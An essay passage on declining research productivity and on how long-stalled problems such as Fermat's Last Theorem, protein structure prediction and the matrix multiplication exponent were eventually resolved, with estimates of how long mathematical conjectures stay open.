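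Accounting for researchers' ability also lowers the estimate of β. Ekerdt and Wu's data for this period give a β of about 1.8 without this adjustment. The adjustment makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as fast, which implies a β of about 1. At that value, a constant number of equally able researchers adds the same amount to productivity each year.

Bloom and colleagues thought they had accounted for declining ability, because less talented researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. Ekerdt and Wu explain why dividing spending by average wages can undo this correction. Suppose a laboratory replaces 100 researchers who each earn $100,000 with 200 who are half as able and each earn $50,000. Its spending stays at $10 million, and the total ability it employs is also unchanged. But if average wages have also halved, dividing by them gives 200 researchers instead of 100.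 Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with income per person in place of graduate earnings and got similar results, so the choice of wage series probably doesn't explain most of the decline in research productivity.

The estimate of a 49% fall still assumes that pay reflects research ability. Ekerdt and Wu infer part of the fall from the widening spread of researchers' earnings, but earnings also spread out, though less, among workers without degrees. A 2026 appendix to their paper gives evidence that doesn't depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in a group of Americans first surveyed in 1997 scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, with no such change among other workers. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the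 patent. Ekerdt and Wu note that the burden of knowledge could also explain some of the difference in citations.

Institutions may also waste more effort than they used to. Cowen and Southwood suspect that many people counted as researchers spend much of their time on administration or teaching. Bloom and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that companies may do more research to protect their existing products. It is hard to say how much this matters because there are few good records of how researchers spent their time in the 1930s. Grant applications and slow universities can't explain much of the chip result, which is based on company spending.

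These causes multiply, so several moderate ones could account for a large decline. If researchers now lose half their time to work that their predecessors didn't have to do, each result takes twice as much researcher time. Lower average ability doubles that again, and the burden of knowledge multiplies it by 1.8, for a total increase of about sevenfold. That would account for most of the eightfold decline since the 1960s without any shortage of ideas. The calculation is generous, because the figure for lost time is invented and the causes overlap. Larger teams, for example, need more administration. Still, it shows that we can't infer how hard ideas have become to find from the size of the decline alone.

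Cowen and Southwood also doubt that researchers have become as unproductive as the 41-fold figure suggests, because their wages haven't fallen accordingly. This objection seems weaker because a 1% improvement is worth more in a larger economy, so an employer can afford to pay as much as before for a smaller percentage gain.

Their better objection is that any comparison across decades needs a product that has existed that long. Corn and computer chips qualify, but running a social network doesn't, because nobody was researching it in the 1960s. If progress moves to new fields, studies of old ones will make research look less productive than it is. Bloom and colleagues checked this with economy-wide figures, which include new products, and still found a sharp decline in research productivity. So new fields haven't made up for the decline in old ones, at least in measured economic growth.

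### Do new ideas still lead to growth?

Most of these explanations assume that researchers are producing fewer useful ideas for their effort. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tested this by examining how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth. It tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research was rising. After controlling for research spending, it found no systematic evidence of a long-run decline in patenting.

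Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth, controlling for growth in their patents, declined. Something other than patented ideas seems to have become scarcer or less effective.

One objection is that patents are a bad measure of ideas. Cowen and Southwood point out that some of the increase in patenting reflects better opportunities and stronger incentives to patent. They also describe an index of breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later, heavily cited ones. The index peaked in the 1990s and then fell. Its fall weakens Charles Jones's argument from rising counts of breakthrough patents. It also fits poorly with the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which reports little evidence of a decline common to all firms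 in high-quality patenting.

The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence that firms haven't simply begun to patent trivial ideas. If they had, an extra 10% of patents should now go with less growth than it once did. But firms also make many improvements that they never patent. If those have become harder to find, growth would decline after controlling for patents, as Fort and colleagues found. Their results make a general shortage of patentable ideas less likely, but they don't rule out a shortage of other kinds of ideas.

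Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell, in which case more research won't help much. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this to AI. If the main problem is that each researcher achieves less, a huge number of AI researchers could make up for it. But if the problem is getting ideas to market, those researchers would produce more ideas that the economy is slow to use.

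### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Another way to look for a decline is to measure whether new work replaces old work or adds to it. Park, Leahey and Funk did this with citations to papers and patents. To score a paper, they give each later paper +1 if it cites the original but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references, then average these values. For example, if six later papers cite only the original, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

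Disruption scores rest on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors stop citing them. Park, Leahey and Funk found that average scores fell over several decades for both papers and patents, across broad fields.

Holst and co-authors replied that much of this decline comes from gaps in the citation data. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common among older papers, which makes older research look more disruptive than it was. If 20% of early papers had missing references and only 5% of recent ones did, and every other paper scored zero, the average would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 with no change in the science.

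Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains statistically and practically significant when they exclude or adjust for these papers. They also said that Holst's data contained unusually many such papers. The dispute is partly about how large the remaining decline is.

Longer reference lists can lower a paper's score on the index even when the work is just as original. Suppose a later paper that cites a new paper has a 5% chance of also citing each of the new paper's references. The chance that it cites none of them is 60% if the new paper has 10 references, but only 21% if it has 30. Park, Leahey and Funk used adjusted versions of the index to allow for this and still found a decline. Even a real decline would not be direct evidence that ideas are running out, because the index measures how later authors cite a discovery, not how much effort the discovery took.

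### Should we have expected this all along?

Alexander argues that Bloom's results shouldn't surprise anyone. He thinks we should expect exponentially growing effort to produce constant progress by default, because the alternative is absurd. If economic growth had increased in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would have risen from about 2% a year to 50%. Someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. If gains in life expectancy had kept pace with the number of medical researchers, people would have become immortal during the baby boom.

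He extends the argument to ancient Greece, which by his rough estimate had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West. We don't seem to make a thousand times as many great discoveries as the Greeks did. Bad PhD programmes can't explain a decline this long and general, so he concludes that only the easy-discoveries explanation works.

These examples are good evidence against the assumption that growth rises in proportion to the number of researchers. They are weaker evidence for Alexander's own default. In the growth formula, long-run growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. Effort in the US economy grew by about 4.3% a year, so a β of 1 would give growth of 4.3%, and a β of 3.4 would give about 1.3%. Both are constant progress from exponentially growing effort, but over a century productivity would rise about 70-fold under the first and less than fourfold under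 the second:

| β | Annual growth | Productivity after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | about 70 times higher |
| 3.4 | 1.3% | about 3.5 times higher |

The default therefore predicts steady progress but not its speed, and even the steadiness depends on the supply of ideas. In Kortum's model, exponentially growing effort gives constant percentage gains only if the tail of possible results is Pareto. If results have a ceiling, the gains shrink however fast effort grows. Marathon running, Alexander's own example, may have such a ceiling. The world had two marathons in 1900 and now has more than 800, yet records have improved at a steady or declining rate.

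Some of his comparisons also use measures that could never have grown in step with the number of researchers. Ten founders of psychology produced ten insights that each deserve a page in an introductory textbook, and he asks whether 100,000 psychologists should produce 100,000. No introductory textbook could run to 100,000 pages, so the count would level off even if the later insights were just as good.

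The data include exceptions in both directions. Cancer research grew more productive for about a decade, then less productive, and cotton research improved on one of the two measures. Growth in total factor productivity fell after 1973 even though research effort kept rising. Alexander accepts that trends can break, citing the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowing of chip progress. His default is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but specific evidence about a field should override it.

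It also raises the question of what happens when the number of researchers can no longer grow exponentially. Alexander answers that people who dismiss exponential trends as impossible have a bad record, and that AI may eventually supply the missing researchers. If it doesn't, the formula predicts that growth will slow. Ekerdt and Wu show how uncertain the result is. With population growth of 1% a year, long-run income would grow 0.33% a year if β is 3 and 2% if β is 0.5.

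### What an average can hide

Bloom's data are good evidence that the American research population has had to grow to keep technology improving at its usual rate, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular problem. Suppose 100 researchers are divided evenly among ten problems and their total output halves. Every problem may have become twice as hard, or five may be exhausted while the other five are as productive as ever. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, half the researchers should move to something else.

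A long decline in one field can also reverse. Between 1970 and 2007, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per unit of research fell 11-fold. By 2014 it had roughly doubled, to about a fifth of its 1970 level. The earlier decline therefore didn't prove that drug discovery was nearly finished, although these figures cover only seven years of recovery.

The figures also don't track individual researchers. If every researcher in a field runs out of ideas after ten years, but each year a tenth of them retire and newcomers with different ideas replace them, the field's productivity stays constant even though everyone in it eventually stalls. A field's average productivity can also fall without any researcher getting worse, if it keeps hiring less able people.

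We would need to keep a searcher's methods fixed and watch its results, as chess programmers can, to find out whether it has reached its limit. Finding out whether a problem has a limit would require evidence about the problem itself. For chips, some of that evidence comes from physics, since a transistor can't be smaller than the atoms in it. Cowen and Southwood report that the time between chip generations grew from two years to about four after 2014, which might be an early sign of such a limit. It might also mean that the next improvement will come from a different kind of chip.

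## What ended the long stalls of the past?

Averages over a whole field can't explain why one problem stayed unsolved, so this section follows five individual problems over time. They come from number theory, machine learning, biology, computer science and medicine. People worked on each for decades or longer and made little progress, and we ask whether more of the same work would have solved it.

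### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, about 358 years later.

Mathematicians made partial progress for much of that time. Fermat had an argument for n = 4, and Leonhard Euler dealt with n = 3 in the eighteenth century. Only n = 4 and the odd primes need to be settled, because a solution for n = 15, for example, would also give one for n = 5. By 1839 others had proved the theorem for n = 5 and n = 7. Around 1850 Ernst Kummer proved it for the "regular" primes, a large class that includes every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Later mathematicians extended Kummer's methods and, by 1993, had used computers to check every exponent up to four million. Amateurs tried too. A German prize of 100,000 marks, announced in 1908, attracted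 hundreds of wrong proofs in its first year.

The breakthrough came from a different subject. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − x, with a cubic expression in x on the right. For each prime p, we can count the solutions when only remainders after division by p matter. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to suspect that these counts always match the coefficients of a *modular form*, a very symmetrical function from another part of mathematics. A curve with this property is called modular.

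In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey connected this to Fermat. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution, the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

would be so odd that it probably could not be modular. Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that it couldn't be. So anyone who showed that all curves of this kind are modular would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because a counterexample to Fermat would produce a curve that had to be modular and could not be. Wiles, a specialist in elliptic curves, worked on this for seven years and announced a proof in 1993. It had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year.

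Checking more exponents could prove more cases of Fermat's Last Theorem but had no chance of proving the full theorem, because any finite list leaves infinitely many exponents unchecked. Kummer's original theorem also left out infinitely many primes, since it covered only regular primes and infinitely many are not regular. We can't rule out that everybody missed a short proof using nineteenth-century methods. But Wiles's proof depended on several results less than twenty years old, so an equally gifted mathematician in 1900 could not have produced it. Most of the work that made his proof possible came from people studying elliptic curves and modular forms for their own sake.

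### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s had a single layer of adjustable weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there are severe limits on what such a network can do.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. We want it to switch on when exactly one input is 1. That requires

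b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

A network with an extra layer can solve this easily, but researchers had no widely known way to train one, and Minsky and Papert doubted that extra layers would help much. Interest and funding declined for about fifteen years. Researchers probably put little effort into the problem during that time, though the amount is hard to know, so the stall is poor evidence that the problem was difficult.

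In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, which works backwards through a network's layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed applying it to neural networks in 1974. The idea was therefore available for most of the stall, but few of the people who needed it knew about it.

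Networks with several layers soon did useful work, such as reading handwritten numbers on cheques. But for much of the 1990s and 2000s many researchers preferred other methods, and neural networks became a minority interest again. That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. With five guesses per image, their network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled images for five or six days, using two graphics processors made for video games.

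More training would not have overcome the limits of the single-layer perceptron. From 1986 onwards, though, applying existing methods with more data and computing came fairly close to sufficient. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues set a record for recognising handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation, a large network, many distorted copies of the training images, and graphics processors. The 2012 network, AlexNet, also used some newer techniques, including one that randomly switches units off during training, so data and computing don't fully explain its success.

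Neural network researchers could not have supplied that much computing themselves. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012. At that rate, the 2012 training run would have taken more than a century on 1986 equipment. The photographs came from the internet, and people who wanted better video games paid for the processors.

### Protein structure prediction

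A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. By the early 1970s biologists had good evidence that the sequence of amino acids largely determines the shape, but they could not calculate the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has measured progress every two years. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and the teams try to predict the shapes.

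The main score runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom.

For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, the best team's typical score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, scored nearly 60. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all the proteins tested. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, considers a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results.

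Researchers put plenty of effort into the problem during the flat decade. Around a hundred groups took part in a typical contest, and one leading program ran on thousands of volunteers' home computers. Many of the competing programs searched for the lowest-energy shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes to search.

Part of the solution was to compare the protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Positions that tend to change together across thousands of related sequences are therefore probably close together. Cheaper DNA sequencing supplied the sequences, and neural networks learned to find these patterns. AlphaFold's 2018 version predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then looked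 for a shape that fitted them. The 2020 version predicted the shape directly, after training on about 170,000 known structures.

The stall was already ending before AlphaFold, although this was barely visible in the main score. Between the 2014 and 2016 contests, teams' average precision in predicting which amino acids touch rose from 27% to 47%. Academic groups might well have reached AlphaFold's accuracy, though probably several years later.

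Searching more protein shapes with the old programs probably would not have worked, since a decade of faster computers had achieved little. But the breakthrough did depend on earlier work by other groups. AlphaFold learned from 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, mostly for other reasons.

### Fast matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns each. As Quanta Magazine (2021) explains, any method needs at least about n² steps, because the answer has n² entries to write down. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach, so it lies between 2 and 3.

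In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks, which can be multiplied in the same way, and so on down. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which brings the exponent down to log₂7, or about 2.807. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the main improvements since then. These are some of them, with the later result that overtook them all:

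| Year | Exponent at most | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.285 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.147 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.0018 |
| 2014 | 2.3728639 | 0.0008 |
| 2021 | 2.3728596 | 0.000004 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.0015 |
| 2026, old method | 2.371159 | 0.0002 |
| 2026, new method | 2.25 | 0.121 |

There was no improvement between 1990 and 2010. From 1990 until October 2026, the old method lowered the exponent by 0.0043, a hundredth of what researchers had gained in the previous 21 years. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the earlier gain cuts the work about 53-fold and the later one by about 4%. Even these figures overstate the results, because the methods are too cumbersome for matrices of any practical size.

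All the records from 1990 until September 2026 came from the *laser method*, which Strassen introduced in 1986. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The method starts from a calculation other than matrix multiplication, devised by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, that requires as little computation as a calculation of its kind can. It combines many copies of this calculation, then sets chosen inputs to zero until only many separate matrix multiplications remain. Setting inputs to zero can't increase the computation required, so these matrix multiplications together need no more than the combined copies did. The exponent is lower when more of them remain and when they are larger. Later researchers mostly looked for ways to keep more of them.

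*Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) showed that the approach behind the records of the time could never lower the exponent to 2.3725, when the record was already within 0.0004 of that. It also showed that a wide class of variants could never reach 2.3078. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) then made the 0.000004 improvement in the table, and acknowledged that its refinement could not reach 2.3725 either.

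In 2023 Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got past 2.3725 by changing the method. Earlier versions had thrown away one of any two pieces of the calculation that used the same block of variables. The three researchers noticed that by the end of the process the two pieces might be using different parts of the block, in which case both could stay. So the first limit did not hold for the new version of the method. But by October 2026 the new version had got only 0.0013 below that limit and had not reached the limit of 2.3078.

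The effort behind each small gain was growing. Alman and colleagues report that their software could take many days to find a single solution. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the exponent by 0.00016 using large-scale machine learning and an AI system that improves programs. Zadeh adjusted 212,820 numbers at once to lower it by another 0.00002.

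OpenAI's AI systems had already surpassed Zadeh's result when it came out on 6 October 2026. They had brought the exponent below 2.258 in September by a different method, which uses polynomials (expressions such as 2 + 3x + x²), and they reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains why polynomials are a good place to start. Multiplying a polynomial with a terms by one with b terms takes only a + b − 1 essential multiplications, because the values of the product at that many points determine all of its coefficients. Two polynomials with 100 terms each therefore need 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

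The simplest polynomial product is a single number times a polynomial. This is the same calculation as a number times a row of numbers, which is a very simple matrix product. The proof replaces large polynomial products with collections of smaller ones, without extra computation, until only these simple products remain. It then combines them into full matrix multiplications. Amanov and colleagues also proved that these particular ingredients can't give a bound below 9/4.

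On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can get below 9/4, so that is the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the proof also shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, for every n. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, while the answer has 100 million entries. The result surprised many researchers. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues say for decades that they were extremely confident the exponent was 2.

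The limits of the laser method explain the stall near 2.37 much better than the true value, the explanation Maier suggests. With the usual starting calculation, the method could at best have covered about half of the remaining distance to the true value, and even that would have required much larger steps than anyone had been making. The true value can't be the main reason for the stall, because it was 0.12 below 2.37, a gap 28 times as large as everything the method had gained since 1990.

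A proven limit on a method can also be too weak. *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (2018) showed that a far more general method, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's calculations, could not get below 2.16805. This left open values between 2.16805 and 2.25, which we now know the method cannot reach. *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* (2018) pointed out that earlier proofs of this kind each covered only some approaches or some starting calculations. Those proofs were good evidence that researchers should try something else, but they could not show whether it would work. Most researchers kept refining the laser method anyway. Alman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that in all papers on the subject from roughly the past ten years, researchers had been trying to get closer to 2.3078.

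### Drug discovery

In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and co-authors found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold in total. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law. Companies kept up the supply of new drugs by spending much more, so only their efficiency stalled.

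The decline is surprising because the early steps of research had become far more efficient. Scannell and co-authors estimate that during the 1980s and 1990s new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. If discovering drugs depended mainly on the number of attempts, that should have helped a great deal.

They offer four explanations. A new drug has to improve on all existing drugs, many of which are now cheap, much as each attempt by a fixed searcher has to beat its best so far. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and money. And the industry relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which may poorly predict what happens in a patient.

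In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley examined the last explanation. Suppose a laboratory test ranks thousands of molecules, hardly any of which would work in patients. Scannell and Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between the test and the results in patients by 0.1 could matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. If the test is poor, screening more molecules mostly finds more that happen to do well on the test.

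The decline stopped around the time Scannell and co-authors described it. American regulators approved 18 new drugs in 2007 and 59 in 2018. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Scannell and other co-authors concluded that the trend had broken around 2010, and suggested that better information about diseases and a shift towards conditions with few treatments had helped. Human genetics probably helped too. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic evidence links its target to the disease.

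Still, this recovery is much less complete than the other four. Drug research had regained only a small part of its lost productivity by 2014, according to the figures from Bloom and colleagues. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the average cost of developing a drug at large companies rose from about $1.2 billion in 2010 to more than $2 billion in the early 2020s, before adjusting for inflation. Some of the extra approvals are for rare diseases, where trials are smaller and each drug helps fewer people. Companies had already tried the old screening on a very large scale, so more of it would probably not have reversed the decline. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better science and how much from choosing easier targets.

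### When a leading scientist dies

In all five cases several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much depended on who was searching. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Fons-Rosen, 2019) comes closer to isolating that effect by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died at the height of their careers. An early death removes one person from a field at a more or less arbitrary time, while the open problems, instruments and published literature stay the same.

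The three economists assigned papers to each scientist's field by the similarity of their subject matter. They did not use co-authorship or citations, because a death can change who works with whom and who cites whom. They then counted the papers that entered each field before and after the scientist's death, separating those by former collaborators from those by everyone else, and compared the results with fields whose leaders had not died.

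Papers by collaborators fell sharply. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues report that papers by other scientists rose by 8.6% on average, or about four more a year in a field where those scientists had been publishing 50. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and their authors were more likely to be new to the field.

This suggests that some useful work had been possible all along, but the people able to do it had stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that leading scientists tend to keep control of their fields a bit too long. They also found that outsiders were less likely to enter a field where the remaining scientists shared a settled view of the subject, or where the dead scientist's allies still controlled funding and publication, so one death may not change a field's approach much.

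The effect is modest, and the study is limited evidence about stalls, because these fields were not necessarily stalled before the death and a highly cited paper need not solve a problem that had defeated others. The study does show fairly well that the people in a field can limit its progress even when the problems, tools and literature stay the same. A single searcher's repeated guesses share a personal bias, and a group that one person leads may have a similar weakness.

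### Four kinds of change

The causes fall into four groups, and most of the cases belong in more than one:

| What changed | Where it helped |
|---|---|
| New representation | Fermat's Last Theorem, as a question about elliptic curves; matrix multiplication, through polynomials |
| New tool | Neural networks in the 1980s, with backpropagation; protein structures, with neural networks; drugs, with human genetics |
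| More resources | Neural networks in 2012, with more images and computing; protein structures, with more known sequences and shapes |
| New searcher | Protein structures, with DeepMind; matrix multiplication, with OpenAI's systems; the life sciences, with outsiders after a leader's death |

The table can't show how often stalls end. Four of its five cases were included because the stall ended, and the fifth because it at least eased. Suppose 100 problems had stalled by 1900. A historian could tell the same five stories of breakthroughs whether 90 of those problems had been solved since or only five.

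## Can a permanent stall be told from a temporary one?

To find out how many stalls end, we need lists of problems that weren't chosen only because they were solved, and some idea of what a permanent stall looks like. Progress has ended for good in some areas, and each time the best evidence was something other than the length of the stall.

### How progress ends for good

Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. People kept trying for about 2,000 years, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. Every step with these tools finds a point where lines or circles cross, and in algebra that never requires anything harder than a square root. But trisecting an angle of 60 degrees means constructing the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a solution of

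8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

No fraction solves this equation, and a cubic equation with whole-number coefficients that no fraction solves can't be solved with square roots either. The proof covers every possible sequence of steps, including those nobody has tried, so no further attempt can succeed.

Progress can also end because people have nearly reached a limit. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel, such as a radio link, has a maximum rate at which it can carry information almost without errors. Engineers approach this rate with codes that add extra bits to a message so the receiver can correct errors. For decades, good practical codes needed nearly twice the minimum power set by Shannon's theory. In 1993 a new type of code cut the excess to less than 20%, and by 2001 researchers had simulated a code with an excess of about 1%, which is the most that any later code could save.

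Explorers stopped discovering continents because there were none left to find. Sailors first saw Antarctica in 1820, and satellites have since photographed the Earth's whole surface. In 2017 a group of geologists argued that Zealandia, a mostly sunken landmass around New Zealand, should be a continent too, but they added it by changing what counts as one.

In these cases a proof or a map shows whether the stall is permanent. The history of effort alone would have been misleading, especially for codes, where progress was slow for years before 1993 even though much improvement was still possible.

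### A limit on one method

An impossibility proof covers only what it assumes, which is why marking the ruler gets around the proof about angles.

Sorting a list is a more practical example. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, explains why sorting by comparing items two at a time requires a minimum number of comparisons. A list of n items has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and each comparison has two outcomes, so at best it halves the number of orders still possible. A million items therefore need about 18.5 million comparisons. This limit applies only to methods that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a computer can instead count how often each number occurs. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, put this method at about four steps per item, or four million steps for a million items.

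Explosives had a similar history. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the energy per unit weight of explosives rose from about half to about twice that of TNT over roughly a thousand years. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT. Chemists had been working near a true limit, since chemical bonds can store only so much energy, but nuclear fission doesn't use chemical bonds. The laser method for matrix multiplication also had a proven limit, and a different method went below it.

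Even when the limit applies to the problem itself, it may take decades to find out. Liu describes the problem of counting the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, which biologists do to compare DNA. Turning HUMPTY into DUMPTY takes one change. By 1968 there was a method whose running time grows with the square of the strings' length. In 2015 two teams showed that no method can do substantially better if a widely believed conjecture is true. So this stall was probably permanent, but for 47 years nobody could show it.

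### How long do conjectures stay open?

Most stalled problems have no such proof, so we can judge them only by how long they have lasted. Mathematical conjectures are a good place to look for a pattern, because we usually know when they were proposed and settled.

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which were still open. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the share still open halves about every 117 years. The estimate uses both solved and unsolved conjectures. A conjecture from 1950 still open in 2020 counts as 70 years without a solution.

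With a half-life of 117 years, the chance that a given open conjecture falls within the next decade is

1 − 2^(−10/117) ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. In this model, a conjecture that has been open for 300 years has the same chance as one from last year.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) used a similar Wikipedia list of 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved. Their best simple estimate was that an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved each year, which gives a half-life of 69 years and a chance of about 10% per decade. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, although they used much the same material.

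Neither figure describes conjectures in general. A conjecture settled within five years rarely becomes famous enough for a list, which makes the half-life look too long. But Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the half-life look too short. Hisano and Sornette add that the large growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution, and they doubt that the data allow any meaningful conclusion.

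Hisano and Sornette made a forecast anyway, about whether P equals NP, a famous computer science question that dates from 1971 and is still open. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist* had given it a 50% chance of being solved by 2024, based on 18 solved problems. Leaving out unsolved problems made solutions look faster than they are. Hisano and Sornette lowered the chance to 41%, which still seems much too high. At 1% a year, 41% is the chance of solving a problem from 1971 within 53 years, but by 2012 this one had already gone unsolved for 41 of them. For the remaining 12 years, the same rate gives about 11%, or 13% if it rises by 2% a year with the number of mathematicians.

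### Does the chance fall as the stall gets longer?

If some conjectures are much harder than others, the easy ones tend to be solved early, so a long stall is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half of all conjectures are easy, with a half-life of 20 years, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 500 years. A new conjecture then has about a 15% chance of being solved in its first decade. After a century, only about 3% of the easy ones are still open, compared with 87% of the hard ones. A conjecture that has stayed open this long is almost certainly hard, and it has about a 2% chance of being solved in the next decade.

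Laplace's rule of succession, applied to years instead of attempts, gives an even steeper decline. After n years without a solution, the chance of finding one is 1/(n + 2) in the next year and 10/(n + 11) in the next decade.

| Years open so far | Chance in the next decade, half-life of 117 years | Chance in the next decade, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 48% |
| 50 | 6% | 16% |
| 100 | 6% | 9% |
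| 300 | 6% | 3% |

*Measure is unceasing* (2023) set up a test of the rule with 206 open conjectures. It used only their ages to predict that mathematicians would solve between 6 and 16 of them in three years and between 11 and 24 in five. A constant half-life of 117 years would instead give about 4 in three years and 6 in five.

A constant half-life fits Bergal's data so well that it is a little surprising, because conjectures differ in difficulty. Growth in the number of searchers may explain the fit. Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance of resolving a conjecture falls tenfold between its 8th year and its 98th. Hisano and Sornette use world population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, and at their growth rate of about 2% a year, that number would grow sixfold over the same 90 years. The two effects would nearly cancel. If this is right, the steady rate depends on continued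 growth, and without it old conjectures would be resolved less and less often.

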